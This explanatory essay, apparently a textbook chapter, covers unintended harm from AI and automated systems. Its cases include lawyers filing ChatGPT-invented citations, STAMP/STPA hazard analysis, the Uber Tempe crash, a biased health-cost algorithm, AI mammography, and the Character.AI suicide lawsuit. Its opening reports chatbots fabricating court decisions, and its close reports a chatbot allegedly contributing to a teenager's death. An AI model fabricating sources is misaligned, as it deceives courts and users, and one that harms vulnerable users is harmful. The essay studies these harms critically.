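In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, Castel punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the false citations, not just for the original error.

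The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 in November 2026. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, Willison (2025) admits he naively assumed that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

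The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He credits the decline largely to better models and tools, but part of it may come from a delay in counting. The total rose by 1,644 between December 2025 and November 2026, while the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390, so Charlotin presumably found many of the other 254 cases after the courts had decided them. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way. The database also leaves out fabrications that no court noticed and false citations that a colleague removed before filing.

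Penalties have become much larger. An Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Getting caught does not always lead to better checks. On the blog Techdirt, Masnick describes lawyers who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them.

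It is debatable whether the lawyer, the tool or the workflow failed in such cases. ChatGPT gave false answers in *Mata*, but it was a general chatbot, not a legal database. Products made for legal research fabricate too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in tools that look up documents before answering. A lawyer who pays for such a tool can reasonably expect its citations to be real.

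Lawyers still have a duty to check what they file, and checking that a case exists is now easy. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million on record, although Saxena and colleagues rated fake citations as difficult to detect. The service cannot check whether a real case supports the argument, so somebody still has to read the case. As invented cases become rarer, a lawyer who checks only that each case exists may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

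Errors can get through when several people handle a brief and each assumes that another has checked it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two. The third accepted responsibility for the brief's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a British prosecutor cited an invented case, which reportedly came from an AI answer to an ordinary web search. People searching for a document may not realise that an AI answer at the top of the page needs a different kind of check.

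Courts are right to hold lawyers responsible, since lawyers know that citations must be real and can check them in minutes. A firm that requires this check before filing doesn't have to rely on each lawyer remembering to do it. But Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision, or where to look one up, so they depend on the tool much more than lawyers do.

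## Harm when nothing has broken

Some accidents happen although every part of a system does what its designers specified. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of the water that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It kept the water flow low, as a more reliable computer would also have done, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

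### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues from such cases that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a component will behave as specified over time and under given conditions. Safety, as Leveson defines it in *Safety-III*, a paper from January 2026, is freedom from losses that the people concerned consider unacceptable. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but has to know what the valve is connected to before judging whether it is safe. In a column for the magazine Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but less safe to fire in the mall.

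Reliability and safety can conflict. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that does not suit the circumstances. Such operators are unreliable but safe, as is an officer at the benefits office who releases a payment before finishing the required review, because the claimant is about to be evicted.

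Engineers often add backups to make a system more reliable, but backups protect against random breakdowns, not bad design. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software's engineers had been led to expect that such a signal meant the lander had touched down, so the software shut down the engines. A backup computer running the same software would have shut them down too.

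Leveson argues that reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe, but unreliable parts can still cause harm. A car whose brakes often fail is dangerous on any road, and the faulty wage update at the benefits office did harm because the software departed from its specification.

### Accidents as missing constraints

Investigators traditionally explain an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson objects that the choice of events is partly arbitrary. In 1995, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the pilot's entry, including haste, a chart that used a different code from the computer's, inadequate training and the lack of an international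 standard. Each is plausible, and an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilot's haste.

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is the constraint, a limit on behaviour that keeps a system out of dangerous states. At the English reactor, the constraint might have been that cooling must keep pace with the reaction whenever catalyst is present. In STAMP, an accident happens because nobody imposed the necessary constraint or the controls did not enforce it.

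In a control loop, a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the current state of the process. Many accidents happen when that picture is wrong. For example, the lander's software had recorded a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the liquid inside began to react with the catalyst pellets and produce gas. A protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the chimney where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas in the reactor. The operators thought the reactor was warming too slowly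 and added heat. The pressure relief devices worked as designed, but the pressure rose too fast for them.

Both the operators and the designers believed that the liquid could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. The operators had written their own start-up instructions without the necessary experience, and safety engineers had never reviewed those instructions. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper. A STAMP analysis covers all these people because each was supposed to control something.

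One weakness of STAMP is that an analyst can name a control that would have prevented any accident after it happens, so "inadequate control" is close to true by definition. STAMP is more useful if it helps people find the missing constraint before an accident.

### A hazard analysis of the benefits office

That is the purpose of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on STAMP. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps, which the benefits office could follow before training a model.

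The first step is to identify the losses the office wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Two such losses are a claimant becoming homeless and public money going to people who are not entitled to it. A hazard that could lead to the first loss is an entitled claimant going unpaid for longer than she can afford.

Next, the office draws its control structure. Managers set the threshold and the number of officers. The scoring system flags claims and holds payments, and officers review the flags and release the money. The office also marks the feedback each controller receives. Officers see claim forms, and managers see how many overpayments the system has stopped, but neither group sees whether a claimant has fallen behind on rent.

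The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gives four types, and the table shows how they apply to the payment hold.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The system does not hold a payment when the claim is fraudulent. |
| An action is given when it is unsafe | The system holds a payment when the claimant is entitled to it and has no savings. |
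| An action comes too early or too late | The system holds a payment after the money has reached a fraudster. |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The system keeps holding a payment when the claimant's rent is already overdue. |

Each entry names a controller, an action and the context that makes the action unsafe. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, uses the example of a computer that shifts a car into park while the car is moving. The same action would not be dangerous if the car were stopped.

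Finally, the office works out how each unsafe action could come about. A hold might last too long because a wave of redundancies leaves officers six weeks behind with their reviews. Managers see the system stopping more overpayments than ever and conclude that it is working well. Nothing has broken in this scenario, but it suggests a constraint that no hold may last more than five working days unless an officer has spoken to the claimant. To enforce it, the office needs a timer on every hold and a weekly report of how long people have waited.

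Engineers have found similar scenarios in real systems. Wataru Suzuki's 2025 thesis (in MIT's list of STAMP publications) examines plans to partly automate the driving of Japan's high-speed trains. Suzuki identified cases in which a passenger could be caught undetected between the train and the platform doors without any component failing. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to machine learning because analysts who examine training data and models separately can miss hazards that arise between the two. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to people losing control of AI systems.

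There is less evidence that STPA works better than older methods. Leveson admits that scientific comparisons are rare, and considers the best to be a study of a fertiliser plant that had already had a hydrogen fire. Two expert teams analysed the plant's design without knowing about the fire. One used STPA and the other used HAZOP, a standard method in which a team considers what would happen if conditions such as flow and pressure departed from the plan. Both found problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team made 436 recommendations but missed a requirement for a gas valve that had contributed to the fire. However, the study covers only one plant, and John Thomas, who co-wrote it, helped to develop STPA.

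STPA's results also depend on who chooses the losses to analyze. If the benefits office listed only money lost to fraud, its analysts could follow every step correctly and never consider whether claimants could pay their rent.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of "normal accidents" in systems with two features. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to respond. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, and that people should not build the system if such an accident would be catastrophic.

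Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues reply that Perrow considered only one way to make a system safer, redundancy. They largely accept the criticism of redundancy, but point out that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart to leave time to correct a mistake. People also don't have to predict every cause of an accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. Leveson still holds this position. In her 2026 article, she attributes disasters such as Bhopal and Fukushima to a lack of effective controls, which implies that better controls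 could have prevented them.

The two sides agree that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, and disagree mainly about whether people can do enough to reduce the danger. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that organisations choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these do more and run more efficiently, and that precautions tend to erode under pressure to cut costs. Perrow may therefore be too pessimistic about what engineering can achieve but fairly realistic about how organisations behave.

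Loosening the coupling can be as simple as adding a delay. The hosting company Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. The benefits office could likewise wait three days between flagging a claim and holding the payment. It would lose some money to fraud during that time, so someone would have to decide whether the protection was worth the cost.

### Two vehicle standards

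The car industry has separate standards for systems that malfunction and for systems that are unsafe without malfunctioning. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, such as a controller applying the brakes on a motorway because of a damaged memory chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. The worse the rating, the stricter the requirements for design and testing.

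ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from functional insufficiencies in specification or performance. For example, a camera in perfect working order might be unable to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. Circumstances that expose such a weakness are known in the standard as triggering conditions. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to drive itself.

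The two standards call for different kinds of evidence. To test how a car handles malfunctions, engineers can disconnect a sensor or corrupt a message and check whether the car responds safely. For functional insufficiencies, they must find situations the designers did not anticipate. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The aim is to discover the unknown hazardous situations and then make the known ones safer. No search can be complete, so the manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

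### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car.

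The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or stationary |
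| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted where an object would go from its classification and its recent positions. Whenever it changed the classification, it discarded the earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. The sensors tracked Herzberg across the road, but the system did not predict a collision until she was directly in front of the car. According to the NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

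Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had designed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her. If it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to make the collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

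A rough calculation shows how much the late prediction mattered. The system could decelerate at up to *a* = 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could build up by at most *j* = 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed *t* = 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From a speed *v* of 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, the stopping distance is

(*vt* − *jt*³/6) + (*v* − *jt*²/2)²/2*a* ≈ 26 + 16 = 42 metres.

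The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, so it could have stopped easily. With 1.2 seconds left, it was only about 22 metres away.

The car suppressed its braking exactly as designed, so an engineer looking only for the malfunctions that ISO 26262 covers would have found little. ISO 21448 fits the case much better, although ISO did not publish it in full until 2022. The specification was insufficient because it made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks, and the system's performance was insufficient because it could not classify Herzberg consistently. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB described the problem in similar terms when it criticised Uber for not managing the risk of the system's "functional limitations".

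The classification is a borderline case. The system had a category for pedestrians but never put Herzberg in it. If Uber's specification required the system to recognise every pedestrian, this was also a technical failure. But discarding old positions and suppressing braking would still have been design decisions.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings of their behaviour. It had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations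 of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Some of these decisions had a sensible reason, but together they left one distracted person as the only protection in an emergency. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even if a collision was unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging for the same situation, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle situations that Uber's engineers had still not considered.

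### A fraud check that meets its specification

A system can also harm many people through errors that its specification allows. Suppose the benefits service uses its system to check 1,000,000 claims for fraud, and 1 per cent of them are fraudulent. The system meets its specification, which requires it to catch at least 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and flag no more than 5 per cent of honest ones.

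| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags 58,500 claimants, of whom 9,000, or about 15 per cent, have made fraudulent claims. The other 49,500 are honest. As with the sepsis alerts, most flags are wrong because real cases are rare. Here there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

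Catching more fraud would hardly improve the accuracy of the flags. If the system caught every fraudulent claim, 10,000 of 59,500 flags would be right, or about 17 per cent. For half of the flags to be right, it would have to flag only 0.9 per cent of honest claims. Deterring fraud would make the flags less accurate. If the share of fraudulent claims fell to 0.5 per cent, only about 8 per cent of flags would be right, although the system still met its specification. Overall accuracy is not a useful guide either, because a system that never flagged anyone would classify about 99 per cent of claims correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for this one.

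The harm depends on how the service handles the flagged claims. If an officer can review ten flags a day and works 220 days a year, 58,500 flags are a year's work for about 27 officers. A service with 15 officers would end the year with 25,500 claims still waiting, most of them honest. The people waiting might never notice if the service kept paying them in the meantime, but thousands could fall into debt if it held their payments.

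### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. According to industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Its predictions were accurate, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.

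*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm predicted cost as intended, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients whose scores qualified them for automatic enrolment in the care-management programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

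The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it learned this difference in spending and so gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

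The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It worked with the researchers to change the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. The technical repair was fairly simple because the developers could keep most of the data and methods.

News reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, which replied that its cost score was meant to be only one of many factors in choosing patients. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to its parent company, UnitedHealth, demanding that it show the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024, the US government issued a rule requiring health-care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. It is less clear how many hospitals have changed the scores they use.

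### Is a bad specification a failure?

One could object that the specification failed in each of these cases. Uber should have specified that the car must handle jaywalkers, the benefits service should have limited the number of honest people it flagged, and the health-care algorithm should have predicted illness. All three could count as failures under Avižienis and colleagues' broad definition, and Floridi and colleagues would trace them to the design.

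Leveson writes in Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She says that none of the hundreds she has seen in 40 years came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her claim is partly a matter of definition, since an investigator can blame almost any bug on a missing requirement. It also fits some AI incidents badly, such as Lovable's login check, where the requirement was obvious but the code implemented it backwards.

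The objection is therefore mostly right about where the mistakes were made, but it can make deliberate choices sound like oversights. Uber suppressed emergency braking on purpose, to prevent false alarms. A benefits service that accepts a 5 per cent error rate has also made a choice, and a stricter limit would probably let more fraud through. Calling these choices specification failures does not settle what the specifications should have been.

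The distinction also matters for testing, because tests against a specification can show only whether the software does what the specification requires. Engineers at the English reactor could have simulated a thousand faults and confirmed each time that the computer froze its controls. The fraud system would pass its acceptance test, and the health-care algorithm would pass a test of how well it predicted costs for each race. A mathematical proof that software meets its specification has the same limit.

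Finding such problems requires comparing the system's effects with something outside the specification. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs. The benefits service could choose 500 flagged claimants at random, phone them six weeks later, and ask whether they had been paid and whether they had missed rent. The sample should include people whose claims turned out to be honest, who would appear in an ordinary fraud report only as closed cases.

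## What makes a harm unintended, and whether that excuses anyone

Nobody at Uber wanted the car to hit Elaine Herzberg, and nobody designed the health-care algorithm to pass over sick Black patients. Both harms were unintended, but people can be responsible for harms they did not intend. It can also be unclear who was harmed, or whether an AI system caused the harm.

### Harm as a comparison

On the comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If *w* stands for how well a person's life goes, then

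harm = *w*(without the event) − *w*(with the event),

and the event harms the person if the result is above zero. Suppose the benefits office holds a payment for six weeks and the claimant takes out an expensive loan to cover her rent. She is worse off than if the office had paid on time, so the hold harmed her. If the office releases the payment before it is due, the hold makes no difference to her.

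The account has trouble with harms with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the office wrongly holds a payment on the same day that the claimant's bank wrongly freezes her account. Either mistake alone would have made her miss her rent, so the comparison implies that neither one harmed her. We can avoid this result by comparing her situation with one in which neither mistake happened. But the account doesn't specify which events to remove, so someone has to decide.

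### Cancers that screening missed

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows why the comparison matters. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, without AI. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

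The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 women based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers when it used AI and 73.8 per cent when it did not. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

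Compared with no screening, the AI system probably did not harm the 82 women whose cancers it did not help to find, unless a negative result led one of them to ignore a lump. Compared with the usual screening, it harmed a woman only if two radiologists working without AI would have found her cancer early enough to improve her treatment. This could happen if a low risk score sent her mammogram to a single radiologist and a second one would have noticed the tumour. Some interval cancers are not visible at screening, so no radiologist could have found them.

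The trial cannot identify the women who would have done better without AI, because each woman had only one kind of screening. Let *a* be the number whose cancers only the usual screening would have found, and *b* the number whose cancers only AI-supported screening would have found. The groups were almost the same size, so the results suggest that

*b* − *a* ≈ 93 − 82 = 11.

The system may have helped 11 women and left none worse off, or it may have helped 41 and left 30 worse off. Both cases give the same net benefit. Even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain, because the difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant and the data are compatible with a change from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers did rule out an increase of 20 per cent, as they had set out to do.

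Finding a cancer can also be harmful. Judging from the figures, screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without it (about 338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. So many of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives. But some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, and a woman who has surgery for one of these is worse off, even though the system correctly detected cancer.

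A health service could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence, especially since it also reduced radiologists' workload. But an average benefit does not show that the system harmed no one, so it is not a full answer to a woman who asks about her own case.

### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable

To tell whether someone intended a harm, we can ask whether their plan would have failed without it. Suppose a manager lowers the benefits office's threshold to stop overpayments, knowing that some families will fall into debt. The manager would be relieved if none did, so they foresaw the debts but did not intend them. If they had lowered the threshold to discourage people from claiming, they would be disappointed if nobody was discouraged, so they would have intended that harm.

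A commenter on Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing a finer scale from law. The table applies it to families who fall into debt because of payment holds.

| Term | What the person knew | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The harm was the purpose, or a means to it. | Managers hold payments so that people will give up claiming. |
| Oblique intent | The harm was a known side effect. | Managers want to stop overpayments and know that the holds will put some families into debt. |
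| Recklessness | There was a known chance of harm. | An officer warns that holds may lead to debt, and managers continue without looking into it. |
| Negligence | The person should have known of the chance. | No manager thinks about rent, though any officer could have raised it. |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know. | A hidden flaw in a bank's new software turns a one-day hold into a closed account. |

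Legal systems draw these lines in different places. Under some laws, a person intends any result they know to be practically certain, whatever their purpose. In the ordinary sense of "unintended", every row below the first is an unintended harm, from a known side effect to a complete surprise.

Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make someone negligent. The Swedish researchers knew that screening would miss some cancers, but the alternative would have missed some as well. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test, on which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

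*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a phone call costs the benefits office £5 and would prevent a 2 per cent chance that a claimant loses £10,000 through eviction. The expected loss is £200, so the office should make the call. The test is less helpful if nobody can estimate *P*, or if *L* is a death that people are reluctant to price.

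### Misuse

Misuse can fall at different points on this scale, because the term describes what a user does, not what the provider knew. Some writers reserve it for using AI to cause harm on purpose. Foreseeable misuse is broader and covers any use that falls outside the instructions but that the provider could reasonably have expected.

Suppose a company sells the benefits office an assistant for drafting letters, with instructions not to use it for decisions. When officers fall six weeks behind, they start pasting in claims and asking whether to pay them. They are ignoring the instructions, but the company could have expected this of overworked people with a tool that answers any question. If claimants lose money, the officers may be at fault for relying on the answers, but their misuse would not excuse the company, which may also be at fault for doing nothing to prevent it.

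### Structural causes

In 2019, many discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division focuses on the last step before a harm, when a person misuses a system or the system behaves in an unintended way. It leaves out the incentives that made that step likely. They suggested that if an avalanche buries a hiker, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set off the avalanche.

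Their historical example is the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise everything or nothing, and this helped widen the war. Nobody misused the trains, and they did not malfunction. AI could create similar pressure if it helped one country track another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country might strike early in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

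Competition between companies can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose two companies could each spend three more months testing a chatbot. Each might accept the delay if the other did too, but a company that waited alone would lose customers, so neither waits. Replacing one manager, cautious or careless, would change little, because the successor would face the same choice. A rule that bound both companies could change the outcome.

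Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply the argument to the Tempe crash. They write that Uber's engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. In findings published later, the NTSB gave technical reasons, such as false alarms and interference between radars. Both explanations may be true. False alarms are a technical problem, but a company under less pressure might have solved it before testing on public roads.

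Whittlestone broadly agrees with the argument but treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category. The Tempe crash involved both bad incentives and poor engineering decisions, so it makes little sense to ask what share of such risks is "structural". We can still ask how much different incentives would have reduced a particular risk.

Krueger (2023) objects more sharply to the original division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, arguing that calling a harm an accident absolves developers who should have known better. Krueger was writing about existential risk, but the point also applies to ordinary products. Several readers disagreed. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents, and that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was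 the more forgiving word, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point. Competitive pressure may explain why a company cut its testing short, but the company still decided to do so. That pressure also extends responsibility to people the older division tends to overlook, such as legislators who could have set a common rule.

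### "It was an accident"

The disagreement over the word matters because companies and officials can use it in a simple defence:

1. We did not intend the harm.
2. A harm that nobody intended is an accident.
3. Nobody is responsible for an accident.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

The first step is often true, but the argument fails because "accident" changes meaning between the second step and the third. If an accident is any unintended harm, the second step is true by definition, but the third is false. A driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare does not intend to hit anything, but he is responsible if he does. If an accident is a harm that nobody could have foreseen, the third step is plausible, but the second is false, because many unintended harms are easy to foresee.

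A provider that wants to use the defence therefore has to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, which becomes much harder after the first report. When the bank's flawed software first closes a claimant's account, the benefits office may have had no way of knowing. If the office receives her complaint and changes nothing, the next closure is negligent at best, and it is reckless if a manager read the complaint and decided to ignore it.

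The report counts as a warning only if it is credible, reaches someone who can act on it, and describes a case similar enough to the next one. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg relied on a difference between cases when he refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI until a related state case ended. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a claim of failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others.

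Widely used products also make rare harms foreseeable. If a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one case in *N* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose one conversation in ten million leads to a serious injury. The risk to a single user is negligible, but a company whose chatbot has 50 million conversations a week should expect about five injuries a week, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. The company can therefore foresee that some users will be injured, even though it cannot foresee which ones.

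### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts are now considering how far this reasoning applies to chatbots whose users died by suicide or harmed themselves. The first major case concerned Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the app before his death, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, as well as the company's founders and Google.

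Garcia's claims cover much of the range from intentional to accidental harm. A Tech Policy Press case summary lists intentional infliction of emotional distress, negligence, and strict product liability, which does not require proof of fault. Garcia also alleged that the company had deliberately targeted children.

In its main defence, Character.AI argued that the chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that users had a right to receive them. This had little to do with whether the company could have foreseen the harm. A commentary published by the think tank AEI notes that a great deal of precedent supported the company. Courts had dismissed earlier claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

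In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that she found the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she refused Google's request to rule out its liability for aiding Character.AI. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway as writing that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app.

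At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the judge had not found that the company caused the death. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope. In July 2025 the court denied the defendants' request for permission to appeal immediately, according to slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026).

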